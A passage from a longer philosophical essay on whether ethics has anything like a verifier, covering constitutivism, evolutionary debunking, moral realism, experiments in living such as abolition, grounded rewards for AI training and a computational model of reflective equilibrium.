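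Velleman (1996) argues in *The Possibility of Practical Reason* that such an aim has to specify what counts as success. A beginner told only that the object of a game is to win can't start playing, because they don't know what counts as a win. "Do the best thing" and "do what you have most reason to do" are just as uninformative to a person deciding how to act. Velleman doubts that anyone could work out what counts as success in acting by analysing the concept of a reason, any more than they could deduce checkmate from the concept of winning.

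Constitutivists look for the answer in the nature of acting instead. Their argument, in its most ambitious form, has four premises:

1. Every action has a certain aim, and having it is part of what makes something an action.
2. An aim sets a standard of success for whoever has it.
3. Nobody can opt out of acting.
4. The standard has moral content, so that cruelty, for example, falls short of it.

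If all four are true, a cruel person is like a chess player who gives away a queen for nothing, because both do badly at something they are already trying to do.

### Three candidates for the aim

Katsafanas (2018), in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, defines an activity's constitutive aim as one that every instance of the activity has, and that is part of what makes it an instance of that activity. Checkmate need not be a player's only aim. A father who leaves his queen where his six-year-old can take it is playing a more complicated version of chess, in which a second aim takes priority over the first. Velleman (2004), in *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, describes trying to lose as trying to fail in an attempt to win, so a player who drops even that attempt is no longer playing.

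It is harder to see what aim all actions could share, since they include walking to a shop, robbing one, taking a nap and brushing one's teeth. Constitutivists have suggested several possible aims.

For Velleman, the built-in aim of action is self-understanding. People normally know what they are doing without watching themselves do it. He explains this by saying that people have a standing desire to know what they are doing, which they satisfy by forming an expectation of what they will do and then doing it. Someone who wants coffee and walks to the kitchen for a cup understands their own behaviour. They wouldn't understand it if they poured the whole pot down the sink, so the desire discourages them from doing that.

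Christine Korsgaard proposes that action has a built-in principle rather than a built-in aim. As Katsafanas reconstructs the argument, a movement is someone's action only if it comes from the person as a whole rather than from a single impulse. People can step back from their desires, so they need a principle for choosing between them, and some principles unify a person more than others. Korsgaard argues that only Kant's categorical imperative, the rule to act only on principles one could will everyone to follow, unifies a person fully.

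Katsafanas proposes that action has two built-in aims. The first is to act in a way that we approve of and would still approve of if we knew all the motives behind it. The second, which he takes from Nietzsche, is to meet and overcome resistance. For example, he says he aims to write his chapter in a way that gives him difficulties to overcome.

Chess players who disagreed about the object of the game could look it up in FIDE's laws, but constitutivists have to infer the aim of acting from a theory of what action is, and they start from different theories. Their inferences are also open to doubt. For example, most people brushing their teeth would presumably be happy to meet no resistance, which counts against the claim that all action aims at finding resistance and overcoming it.

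Katsafanas warns that this whole approach tempts philosophers to build their conclusions into the definition of action. If someone defines driving as operating a vehicle while obeying traffic law, it follows that every driver has a reason to stop at red lights, but only because the definition includes the law. It doesn't follow if driving just means operating a vehicle. He argues that Velleman and Korsgaard both begin with a thin idea of action and later rely on a richer one. Velleman's evidence, for example, supports the claim that people want some knowledge of what they are doing. To show that they have more reason to do what they would understand better, he would need to show that they want as much of that knowledge as possible.

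### From having an aim to having a reason

The second premise seems plausible in chess, where a player who wants checkmate has a reason to make a rook move that brings it closer. But suppose that terrorism has the constitutive aim of killing many civilians for a political goal. The premise then implies that a terrorist has a reason to plant a bomb in a crowded place. To avoid this conclusion, some philosophers say that an aim gives reasons only to people who have a reason to pursue it. Others say that, to be rational, people must either take the means to their aim or give it up. Constitutivists can accept the second version, since nobody can give up the aim of acting if the third premise is true. The first version is a bigger problem for them, because people would need a reason to act at all before the aim of acting could give them reasons.

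Velleman raises a related difficulty for his own view. A person with a cat allergy can deplore their swollen nose even though their immune system is working as designed. If a desire for self-understanding regulates behaviour in a similar way, he asks, why should anyone regard it as an authority? He concedes that being unable to give up the desire isn't the same as approving of it. His answer is that people adopt making sense as a norm because this makes the process already guiding them more regular and easier to understand. The authority then comes partly from people accepting the norm, whereas a checkmated player has lost whether or not they accept the rules.

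### Agents and shmagents

David Enoch attacked the third premise in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, quotes the central passage, in which someone is unmoved by the aim of acting. They accept that they may not count as an agent without this aim, but ask why they should be an agent. They are happy to be a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks the aim. Similarly, a person can push chess pieces around without caring about checkmate, and no rule of chess gives them a reason to care. If agency is like chess, its standards bind only those who have some other reason to take part.

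Velleman replies that anyone who asks whether to enter the game of agency is already playing it, since asking means thinking about what to do. People can leave the game by jumping off a bridge or just dozing off, but deciding to leave is itself a last action.

Ferrero gives two reasons why agency differs from chess. First, agency covers every other activity, so someone who gives up chess for gardening is still acting. Second, people can step outside chess to consider whether it is worth playing, but they cannot step outside agency to consider whether it is worth acting, because considering reasons is part of what agents do. There could be creatures with no interest in agency, but one that recited Enoch's speech would be no more of a challenge than a parrot trained to say it. Enoch also imagines someone who takes part half-heartedly or under protest. A person forced to play chess at gunpoint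 can merely go through the motions, but Ferrero answers that going through the motions is itself something people do on purpose.

Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, agrees that it would be self-defeating for an agent to become a shmagent. But this leaves out shmagents who are already outside agency and are considering whether to enter it. Ferrero would deny that such a creature could consider anything. Whether he is right depends on what counts as an agent. If anyone who acts intentionally is an agent, there is hardly room for a shmagent who weighs arguments. But if agents must also be guided by the categorical imperative, plenty of people seem able to weigh arguments without being agents. Katsafanas similarly holds that the shmagency objection fails against an aim that all intentional activity has, but succeeds against one that only a more refined kind of activity has.

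In *Shmagency Revisited* (2010), Enoch answers that standards built into agency might still be as arbitrary as any desire people happen to have. They would matter if there were an independent reason to be an agent, but then constitutivism wouldn't fully explain why anything matters. Katsafanas quotes a sharper version from Enoch, that "you can't help doing this" supports "you should do this" no better than "you do this" does. For example, an alcoholic may have an inescapable craving, but it hardly follows that they should have another drink.

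Katsafanas replies that constitutivists start from what people inescapably aim at, not from what they inescapably do. Stumbling on a kerb has no standard of success unless someone stumbles on purpose, as an actor might. An alcoholic who aims to drink has a reason to drink, though other aims may outweigh it. On this account, every aim gives reasons, and an aim's being inescapable only means that everyone has those reasons. But a reason that everyone has can still be weak. A person might have a reason to understand themselves better but stronger reasons to do something else, whereas in chess nothing outweighs checkmate in deciding who won.

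Other defenders think it is a mistake to demand a reason to be an agent. In *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, Paakkunainen (2018) argues that constitutivism doesn't need one. In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein (2015) argues that both sides have misidentified where the norm's authority comes from, which has made the objection seem stronger than it is. The third premise therefore has a reasonable defence, as long as people cannot act without the aim.

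### How much morality the aim contains

Constitutivists disagree about what their standard requires. Korsgaard hopes to derive the core of modern morality from it. Velleman expects only norms that "favor morality without requiring or guaranteeing it". The least ambitious version contains only the rule that people should take the necessary means to their ends. Sharon Street looks for the constitutive features of valuing rather than acting, and finds no standard beyond making one's values cohere.

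Katsafanas describes a man called Allen who wants to murder his uncle, for revenge and for an inheritance. Allen feels no guilt about hurting people and believes he won't be caught. The rule about means requires him to get a weapon. He meets Street's standard if his values are consistent. He meets Velleman's because he knows exactly what he is doing and why, and Velleman denies that anyone can extract our moral code from facts about agency. Katsafanas argues that the two aims he attributes to action have important consequences together, but it isn't obvious that they rule out the murder. Allen might approve of it with full knowledge of his motives, and killing a well-guarded uncle would give him more resistance to overcome.

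Korsgaard's principle does condemn the murder, but Allen seems unified enough to make a plan, wait for his moment and carry it out. Korsgaard can say that unity comes in degrees and that he has too little of it. But if some unity is enough for acting, nothing so far commits Allen to having more, which Katsafanas calls the maximization problem. Checkmate is all or nothing, whereas a person who wants to know something about themselves, or about quantum physics, can be satisfied with very little.

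The third and fourth premises are thus hard to defend together. An aim that nobody can avoid seems to demand little more than consistency, while a murderer seems able to lack any aim demanding enough to forbid murder.

### Morality as a tool for living together

*Agency as Normative Kind* (2025) argues that constitutivism is a form of Aristotelianism with new terminology. Aristotelians judge a thing by the standards of its kind, so a good knife is one that cuts well. The same idea could apply to morality instead of acting. If morality exists to do a job, people could judge a moral rule by how well it does that job.

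The philosopher Philip Kitcher develops a view like this in *The Ethical Project* (2011). Early humans lived in small groups and depended on one another, but their sympathy was limited. One of them might take more than a fair share of the meat or ignore a companion in trouble. Kitcher calls these altruism failures. They caused quarrels that took much time and effort to repair, and people invented shared rules to prevent such failures. On his account, ethics is a social technology, and it makes progress when it gets better at solving the problems it is for. He defines moral truth in terms of this progress, so that a rule is true if people would keep it however much further progress they made.

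The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry argues that morality has a related function, cooperation. His theory lists seven kinds of behaviour that solve problems of cooperation: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing things fairly and respecting others' property. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse searched ethnographic records of 60 societies and found 962 moral judgments of such behaviour, 961 of them positive. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where people admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of anyone.

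This is strong evidence about what people praise. But Curry and colleagues tested the theory against human judgments, much as McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested Maia against human moves. A theory could pass such a test by predicting every judgment in the archive, including any that are mistaken.

The function Kitcher assigns to morality lets people criticise their own rules, since a popular rule may make altruism failures worse. The usual objection is that serving a function doesn't make something right. A good hammer drives nails well, but that doesn't settle whether anyone should build a fence. A group might end its quarrels by uniting against a despised minority, which appears to serve morality's function if that function is to keep the peace within the group.

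Kitcher can answer the second example by saying that persecuting the minority is itself a large-scale altruism failure. To the general objection, he replies that nobody chooses moral rules from a position outside all of them. People grow up inside a practice that their ancestors began, and the problem it addressed remains, because people still depend on others whose needs they tend to ignore. For this reason, he gives priority to morality's original function when it conflicts with one acquired later.

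The reply resembles Velleman's and Ferrero's, and has a similar weakness. People may need some remedy for limited sympathy in order to live together, but many sets of rules would provide one, including some that treat certain people much better than others. To choose between them, people have to decide whose needs count and how much.

### Scoring the two proposals

The table compares both proposals with the five properties of checkmate from the previous section.

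| | An aim built into acting | A function of morality |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of opinion | Partly: the aim may be a fact, but some versions depend on what the agent approves of | Partly: what a rule does is a fact, but people must judge which effects count |
| Cheap to compute | No | No: the effects may take generations to appear |
| Covers new cases | Yes, if every action has the aim | Yes in principle, but a new rule has no record |
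| Learner cannot alter it | Doubtful | No, if the measure is visible conflict |
| The goal itself | Disputed | Disputed |

The fourth row is doubtful for Velleman's version because people can come to understand themselves better either by doing what fits their idea of themselves or by changing that idea. A man who has cheated his business partner may be puzzled by what he did until he decides that he is a ruthless person, and after that his next fraud makes sense to him. The row is doubtful for Kitcher's version because a government can reduce visible conflict by frightening the victims into silence, without remedying any altruism failure.

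### A lie that protects a friend

Suppose Ben is hiding in Nora's house. A man who secretly intends to kill Ben knocks and asks whether he is there. Nora has guessed the man's intention and tells him that Ben left an hour ago. Kant discussed a case like this in 1797 and concluded that the lie was wrong.

Korsgaard's *The Right to Lie* (1986) starts from the same imperative but reaches a more complicated result. One of Kant's formulas asks whether a principle would still work if everyone followed it. Lying to murderers would, because the man thinks Nora doesn't know he is a murderer and so has no reason to expect a lie. Another formula forbids treating people merely as means, which the lie does, because the man can't agree to a deception he doesn't know about. Korsgaard concludes that the second formula describes an ideal and that people may depart from it when dealing with evil. This is sensible,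 but she needed moral judgment to conclude it. Programming the formulas into a proof checker, which the section after next discusses, would not by itself show which one to follow when they conflict.

By Velleman's standard, the lie makes sense if Nora thinks of herself as a loyal friend. Telling the truth may make more sense if she thinks of herself above all as a person who never lies. Betraying Ben makes sense if she has secretly hated him for years. For Katsafanas, much depends on whether she would still approve of the lie if she knew all her motives, and only Nora could say whether she would.

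Kitcher's account seems to favour the lie, since the man at the door is indifferent to Ben's life and Nora is protecting it. But a community that permits protective lies in general may save some people and also make everyone's word less reliable. Finding out which effect is larger would require comparing communities with different rules, the kind of experiment in living that the next section discusses.

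Returning favours, which is on Curry's list, supports Nora's lie if Ben has helped her before. Suppose instead that the man is a police officer and Ben has robbed a neighbour. Loyalty to a friend still supports the lie, while respect for property, deference to authority and perhaps loyalty to the group count against it. The list has no weights for these values. A chess player who can save either a knight or two pawns can at least count the wins that follow from each choice.

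## Whether events can show a moral view to be wrong

Counting wins can settle which of two chess moves is better. People sometimes talk as if events could settle moral views too, for example when they say that history has refuted a doctrine. If events can do this, ethics could have a verifier even if acting has no built-in aim.

### The proton and the burning cat

*Ethics and observation*, the first chapter of Gilbert Harman's *The Nature of Morality* (1977), starts with the principle that saving five people is better than saving one. An emergency doctor can save either one badly injured patient or five others, and saving the five seems right. In a second hospital, five patients each need a different organ, and a healthy person has come in for routine tests. Cutting up that person would save the five, but it seems clearly wrong. The principle fails this test, but the test only compares it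 with people's feelings about an imagined case. Physicists use thought experiments too, but they can also test their theories with real experiments.

Harman's example of real observational evidence is a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, and thinks, "There goes a proton." The best explanation of this thought includes a proton that caused the trail. If the physicist's training explained the thought equally well without a proton, the observation would not be evidence for one.

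Suppose someone turns a corner, sees children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight, and immediately sees that this is wrong. To explain that reaction, we need to mention the children, the cat, the fire and the observer's moral upbringing, but Harman argues that we don't also need to assume the act is wrong. Even if the children burned the cat because it was wrong, their belief that it was wrong explains their behaviour.

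Observations support mathematics indirectly, even though numbers don't affect anyone's eyes, because physicists need mathematics to explain what they observe. But Harman finds no observation whose explanation needs a purely moral assumption. If he is right, a million reactions to cruelty are evidence about the people who had them, just as a million human chess moves are evidence about the players, but the reactions include nothing like the result of a game.

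### Sturgeon's reply

Nicholas Sturgeon, a moral realist, thought that moral facts do explain events. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* sets out his test. If an assumption is irrelevant to explaining an event, the event would have happened even if the assumption had been false. If the children's act had not been wrong, they would have been doing something else, such as stroking the cat, and the observer would not have condemned it. By this test, then, the act's wrongness is relevant to explaining why the observer condemned it.

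Sturgeon applied the same reasoning to history. Slavery was ancient, but vigorous and fairly widespread moral opposition to it first arose in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain, France and the French- and English-speaking parts of North America. His explanation, quoted in Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022), is that slavery in North America was "much worse than previous forms of slavery in Latin America".

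A defender of Harman can ask instead whether the opposition would have grown if every whipping and every sale of a child had happened exactly as it did, but none of it had been wrong. Presumably it would have. Sturgeon accepts this, but says that physics fails the same test. If vapour trails had nothing to do with protons, a physicist with the usual training would still look at one and think that a proton had passed.

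The parallel is partly fair, but rival physical theories can predict different trails, and an experiment can then decide between them. A slaveholder and an abolitionist, by contrast, could agree about everything that happened on a plantation and everything that would happen next, and still disagree about whether it was wrong.

The Pomona page illustrates the remaining dispute with the case of Midshipman Woodworth, who was supposed to lead a rescue of the Donner Party, a group trapped in the Sierra Nevada. His vanity, indecision and indifference to the people he was meant to help explain his conduct. On Harman's view, adding that he was a bad person explains nothing more. On Sturgeon's, these traits are what made him a bad person, so citing them already gives a moral explanation. But even if Sturgeon is right, nobody can infer from Woodworth's conduct that he was bad without already knowing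 that indifference to people in danger is bad.

### A score that wasn't moral truth

Sharon Street's argument, the best known of the evolutionary debunking arguments, casts doubt on the observer's moral sense. Natural selection is a little like training on wins, with surviving offspring as the score. Street (2006) points out in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that a creature that saw danger as attractive, or its own young as enemies, would soon have had no descendants. Selection therefore favoured tendencies to protect oneself and one's family and to return favours, and people in most cultures judge these actions to be right.

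Street claims that natural selection gave people simple tendencies rather than finished moral judgments. These tendencies, some of which chimpanzees seem to share, influenced the judgments that people later made and reflected on. Male lions kill cubs that are not their own, and the mothers soon accept them as mates. If humans had evolved to behave this way, their considered views about killing infants would probably be different.

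She then asks realists how selection is related to the independent truths about value that they believe in. If there is no relation, relying on judgments that selection shaped is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would arrive only by luck. Realists may reply that people can correct these judgments by reasoning. Street answers that reasoning about values means testing some values against others, and that selection also influenced the values used for the test.

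The alternative is that selection favoured people who could recognise the truth about values, as it favoured fast cheetahs. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a rival, which is that people evolved to make certain value judgments because those judgments prompt useful behaviour. The reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface works this way. So does the judgment that we should help people who have helped us, which is just as useful if it is false. The rival explanation is simpler because it doesn't need independent moral truths. Street concludes that realism is mistaken and that what is valuable depends on people's attitudes.

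Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, answers for the realists by considering what follows if the claim that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad is true, and what follows if it is false. If it is true, selection led people towards some good things by making them enjoy food and company, even though it favoured survival rather than truth. If it is false, people are probably badly mistaken about value, and realists can accept that. Skarsaune argues that either way, the dilemma adds nothing to the worries realists already had about moral knowledge.

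This is a reasonable defence of someone who already believes pain is bad, because it explains how they could have come to believe something true. But it doesn't help anyone find out which of the two possibilities is true.

### Unrest when a society ignores people's interests

Harman himself saw a way for evidence to bear on ethics. The average American citizen is not an actual person, but we have plenty of evidence about the average citizen because facts about the average are built from facts about real people. Moral facts might likewise be built from facts about people's interests. Peter Railton develops a theory of this kind in "Moral Realism" (1986).

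Railton begins with a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill abroad and craves milk, which makes him worse. He then happens to drink a lot of 7-Up and feels better. After several such trips he starts to want clear drinks whenever he feels this way, though he doesn't know why they help. What is good for Lonnie has changed what he wants through its effects on him.

Something similar might happen to whole societies. For Railton, an arrangement is morally right to the extent that people would rationally approve of it if they were fully informed and counted the interests of everyone affected equally. If a society largely ignores one group's interests, the potential for discontent grows. Railton compares explaining unrest this way to saying that a roof collapsed under snow because its rafters ought to have been thicker. The "ought" helps explain the collapse, since rafters that thin can't carry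 the load. In the same way, unfair treatment may help explain the rebellions against feudal estates and the campaigns for the vote and for collective bargaining.

The signal, unrest, can appear before anyone has changed their moral opinions. Everyone in a society may believe it is just while morale falls and people stop obeying the authorities. Unrest is therefore partly independent of opinion, as a verifier should be.

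Railton describes most of his account's weaknesses himself. Repression can keep an ill-treated group quiet. Its members may live too far apart to organise, or their upbringing may have taught them to want no more than they have. Children and future generations can't organise at all. Plantation slavery in the New World was one of the most brutal arrangements in history, and it lasted for centuries.

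He expects the process to work best where almost anyone could harm almost anyone else, as with violence, theft and broken promises. It works worse for slavery, caste and the position of women, where one group has far more power than the other. So unrest is least reliable in some of the cases where people most need a check on their moral opinions.

Unrest can also come from the wrong side. When slaveholders in the American South feared that they would lose slavery, their states left the Union and fought a war. A measure of unrest would have counted this as a sign that the slaveholders' interests were being ignored, which in a sense was true. Railton's definition gives a better answer, because it counts everyone's interests equally, and enslaved people lost far more from slavery than their owners gained. But then we are judging slavery by the definition, and unrest is only a rough sign of whether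 a society meets it. No one learned from unrest that interests count equally, and Railton acknowledges that his argument presupposes a particular moral theory.

### Abolition as an experiment in living

Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, proposes a more deliberate test, the experiment in living, in which people adopt a new rule and find out what it is like to live by it. Her 2014 lecture *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* applies this idea to Britain's abolition of slavery.

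Parliament passed the abolition act in 1833, and by 1838 almost everyone enslaved in Britain's Caribbean colonies was free. Defenders of slavery had predicted that freed people would not work without compulsion. In Jamaica, many left the plantations and grew food on their own land. The prediction was false, so a moral view that rested on it lost its support. Events can refute moral views in this way, which matters because people often defend a cruel practice by claiming that the alternative would be a disaster.

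Jamaica's sugar output also fell sharply. A planter who judged the experiment by sugar could say it had failed, while a family that now worked for itself would have judged it by other results. In a chess experiment, both sides would have looked at the same score. Here, someone had to decide whether a free family's vegetables counted for more than a planter's sugar, and no one could decide that from the harvest figures alone.

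### Welfare as a score

An obvious alternative to counting sugar is to count how well people's lives go. If uᵢ is the welfare of person i and wᵢ is the weight that person receives, the score is

W = Σ wᵢuᵢ.

With equal weights, this is total welfare. The table gives invented scores from 0 to 10 for two policies that affect three people now and a fourth, Dee, who will be born later.

| | Policy X | Policy Y |
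|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 6 |
| Bo | 9 | 6 |
| Cy | 3 | 6 |
| Total for the three | 21 | 18 |
| Lowest of the three | 3 | 6 |
| Dee, not yet born | 1 | 5 |
| Total with Dee | 22 | 23 |

The first difficulty is measuring welfare. Surveys often ask people to rate their lives on a scale like this, but Cy may have grown used to hardship and report a 6 under policy X instead of a 3. The lowest score would then be the same under both policies, and X would look better overall. Cy might also use the scale differently from the others. If one of Cy's points represents as much welfare as three of Ana's or Bo's, Cy's scores should be multiplied by 3, and the totals become 27 for X and 30 for Y. Railton's theory also requires comparisons between people. He assumes that fully informed people would largely agree about which of two interests would matter more to them if they were in each person's place.

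Even with perfect measurements, we would still have to decide how to combine them. X has the higher total for the three people, while Y is better for the one who is worst off. Harman's two hospital cases come out the same by total, since five people live and one dies in both, so choosing by total means cutting up the patient in Room 306. Harman considers a theorist who accepts this result and redefines "ought" to mean whatever satisfies the most interests. He replies that such a theorist would do better to drop "ought" and talk only about satisfying interests, which would mean giving up morality in the ordinary sense.

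The last rows of the table concern whose welfare counts. Adding Dee's welfare to the total reverses the ranking, and adding the welfare of a cow or someone in another country could do the same. Measuring Dee's welfare more accurately would not show whether to include it.

Once people have answered these questions, events can settle a great deal. A government that adopts policy X because it expects the lowest score to rise may find that the score has fallen. Many moral disagreements in politics are partly about facts of this kind, and welfare statistics can show which side has the facts wrong.

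### Rewards from the world

Some AI researchers want to train programs on such results instead of on human opinions. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, predict that programs will gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly from experience. When people score a program's proposal before anyone has tried it, the program can't learn that an idea they dislike would have worked. Silver and Sutton therefore prefer grounded rewards, which come from what happens in the world. Training on wins had the same advantage over Karpathy's imagined panel of Go judges.

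In one of Silver and Sutton's examples, a user asks for help to get fitter, and the program's reward combines measurements such as heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps. None of these depends on the user's opinion, but someone has to decide how many steps an hour of sleep is worth. A program rewarded for steps might also encourage a user with an injured knee to keep walking. Silver and Sutton suggest that the user's feedback could adjust the reward, which would catch this mistake, but the user would then be deciding what counts as success.

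*Experience Is More Than Reward*, a response on a personal blog, agrees that an experiment or the actual effect of a treatment can reveal errors that imitation can't fix. It objects that Silver and Sutton don't explain which observations should become rewards, or which should take priority when two conflict. It also argues that they neglect one of the main ways people learn, which is from one another through language. Someone with an injured knee can say so before any measurement shows the damage.

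In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model to play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, using moral rewards they wrote themselves. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. One moral reward, based on utilitarianism, was the sum of both players' points. Another, based on duties, was a penalty for defecting against a player who had just cooperated.

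Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets 0. Suppose also that the penalty is 3 points and that the opponent repeats their last move. The table gives the reward for a single round.

| Reward | Cooperate with a cooperator | Defect against a cooperator | Cooperate with a defector | Defect against a defector |
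|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player's own points | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Both players' points | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Penalty for betrayal | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

If only the current round counts, defecting always earns more under the first reward, and cooperating always earns more under the second, even with someone who never cooperates. The third reward penalises betraying a cooperator but is the same for either move against a defector.

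Tennant and colleagues found that training on moral rewards could make a model give up a selfish strategy it had learned earlier, and that some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games. Their method can therefore teach a chosen standard, and it makes that standard easier to inspect than one implicit in thousands of human ratings. But the game is the same in all three rows, and nothing that happens in it shows which row to use. The researchers made that ethical decision before training, when they wrote the rewards. Someone who thinks it foolish to keep cooperating with a cheat will reject the second reward, however well the model learns to maximise it.

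### How people came to reject slavery

People rejected slavery without a verifier, so perhaps ethics can do without one. Anderson writes, in an abstract for a talk at Ohio State University, that the belief that people have a right not to be enslaved became a nearly worldwide consensus in the nineteenth century. Most people now think that this was moral learning. Anderson asks how they can know this without assuming that their present beliefs are correct.

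The consensus alone is not enough. Any society that judges the past by its own standards will see the changes that led to those standards as improvements. If slaveholders had won every argument and every war, their descendants could have called the spread of slavery an improvement too.

Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, suggests looking at how people's moral views changed. If they changed their minds through learning or discovery, that is a reason to think the new view is better. Experiments in living and reducing bias are two ways this can happen.

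Argument alone seems to have achieved little. Anderson (2015) finds that traditional philosophical arguments, including the Golden Rule, largely failed to overcome the moral biases that racism and inequality had entrenched in the United States. A slaveholder could accept the Golden Rule and still insist that enslaved people were naturally suited to slavery. The Prindle Institute's podcast episode *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018) reports her finding that overcoming these biases took many years and many kinds of people, not just white philosophers debating one another.

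The charge of circularity can be answered fairly well without assuming that slavery is wrong. Courts don't let people judge their own cases, and doctors are wary of a drug trial run by the company that sells the drug. The same reasoning counts against a slaveholder's opinion of slavery. Former slaves such as Frederick Douglass also described slavery from experience, and their writing and speeches were evidence against the claim that Black people were incapable of freedom. People who rejected slavery after hearing them were better informed than before and had relied less on the opinions of those with a financial stake in it.

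Still, this is much weaker than counting wins. People have to decide what counts as a bias, and defenders of slavery accused abolitionists of fanaticism. The process can also correct only the errors that its participants can expose. Enslaved people could testify about slavery once others were willing to listen, but pigs can't testify about farming. And no experiment would refute someone who knew all the facts about slavery, had nothing to gain from it, and still denied that other people's suffering mattered, though few people would say this.

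A stranger argument from this history, published in the magazine The Philosopher, is that the few opponents of slavery in the ancient world may not have been justified, because no one had yet tested their arguments against those on the other side. If they weren't justified, they didn't know that slavery was wrong, and if truth depends on knowledge, it was not yet true that slavery was wrong. The step from knowledge to truth is doubtful, since the Riemann hypothesis is presumably true even though no one has proved it. The step is more plausible for a constructivist, who thinks that moral truth comes from a procedure. But a constructivist can also say that slavery was always wrong because an ideal procedure would always have rejected it, even if no one had yet carried one out.

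### Whether the trend can be extrapolated

If past moral change was progress, a program might learn its direction and move beyond present opinion. Qiu and colleagues (2024) created *ProgressGym* to study this possibility. They trained language models on texts from different centuries, from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. One test is to follow human values as they change, and another is to predict the next change. A third concerns the influence people and AI systems have on each other's values.

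The simplest kind of extrapolation continues a trend in a straight line. If approval of some practice was 80 per cent in one period, 60 in the next and 40 in the one after that, the forecast is 20. A model could make many such forecasts correctly, but it would be predicting future opinions as Maia predicts human moves, and it would reproduce the mistakes in those opinions too.

The history of slavery also shows how a trend can mislead. The number of Africans whom traders shipped across the Atlantic rose in each quarter of the eighteenth century. A forecaster in 1775 who had only the figures up to then would have predicted more slavery, not abolition. Railton doesn't expect steady movement towards better norms either. He thinks history can provide something like experimental evidence about which practices work in which conditions. But a forecaster needs a moral standard to decide which historical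 trends are worth continuing.

AI systems may also change the trend they are supposed to predict. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu and colleagues argue that language models learn people's beliefs and repeat them, and people become more confident in those beliefs because the models seem to agree. They found that the variety of ideas in recorded ChatGPT conversations fell after some new versions were released. If a model forecast 20 per cent approval for a practice, and reflected that forecast in what it told millions of users, it could help to make the forecast come true. The next survey would match the forecast whether or not the practice deserved to lose support.

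## Whether coherence, proof or agreement can check a moral view

Most moral philosophers test their views without experiments. They ask whether a view fits the rest of what they believe, whether it follows from premises they accept, and whether other careful people have reached it too. Computers can now do some of this checking, and some AI researchers train language models on coherence instead of human labels.

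### Adjusting judgments and principles until they fit

The main method for making moral beliefs coherent is reflective equilibrium. Nelson Goodman first proposed it for rules of inference, and John Rawls later gave it its name and brought it into ethics, as Beisbart and Brun (2024) recount in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes Rawls's procedure. A person starts from considered judgments, the ones they make when they know the facts, are calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. They then look for general principles that would explain these judgments and extend to new cases. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, they may revise either, and they stop when their principles and judgments agree.

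In Harman's two hospital cases, the principle "always save the greatest number" fits the judgment about the emergency doctor but conflicts with the judgment about the organ transplants. Someone who holds both judgments can drop the principle, add a rule against killing, or change their mind and accept that the surgeon may operate.

In narrow reflective equilibrium, the person changes their first judgments only slightly. In the wide form, which Rawls preferred, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for each, and theories from other fields. For example, they might trust their own reaction less after learning from psychology that people judge such cases differently depending on which one they hear first.

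### A program that reaches equilibrium

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) turned the narrow form into a computer model in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*. A topic is a fixed list of sentences with known logical links between them. At any time, a person accepts some of the sentences, rejects others and has a theory, which consists of a few sentences that serve as principles. The model gives this combination three scores. Account measures how closely the theory's implications match what the person accepts. Systematicity is higher when few principles imply many sentences. Faithfulness measures how many of the person's original judgments have survived. In the published examples, the total is

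0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness.

Each score is 1 − x², where x is the shortfall. If a topic has seven sentences and the person has dropped or reversed two of their original judgments, faithfulness is 1 − (2/7)², or 0.92.

The program picks the theory with the highest total for the current judgments, then the judgments with the highest total for that theory, and repeats until neither changes. It always stops, because the total never falls and the number of combinations is finite.

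In one example, sentence 1 implies sentences 3, 4 and 5 and rules out 6, while sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and rules out 4. The person starts by accepting sentences 3 to 7. The table shows the program's steps, with totals calculated from the model's formulas.

| Step | Principles | Accepts | Rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a theory | 2, 3 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | | 0.970 |
| Revise the judgments | 2, 3 | 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 4 | 0.987 |
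| Choose a theory | 2 | 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 4 | 0.991 |
| Revise the judgments | 2 | 2, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 4 | 0.992 |

The person gives up sentence 3 in the end because a theory with a single principle scores better without it. But at the first step, sentences 1 and 7 would have done just as well as 2 and 3, and the program chose between the pairs at random. If it had chosen 1 and 7, the person would have ended up accepting 1, 3, 4 and 5 and rejecting 2 and 6, also with a total of 0.992.

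Beisbart and colleagues ran the program from 500 random starting points on this topic. In 95 per cent of the runs, it reached the highest total possible for that starting point. The procedure is therefore good at producing coherence as the model defines it.

### Coherent views that contradict each other

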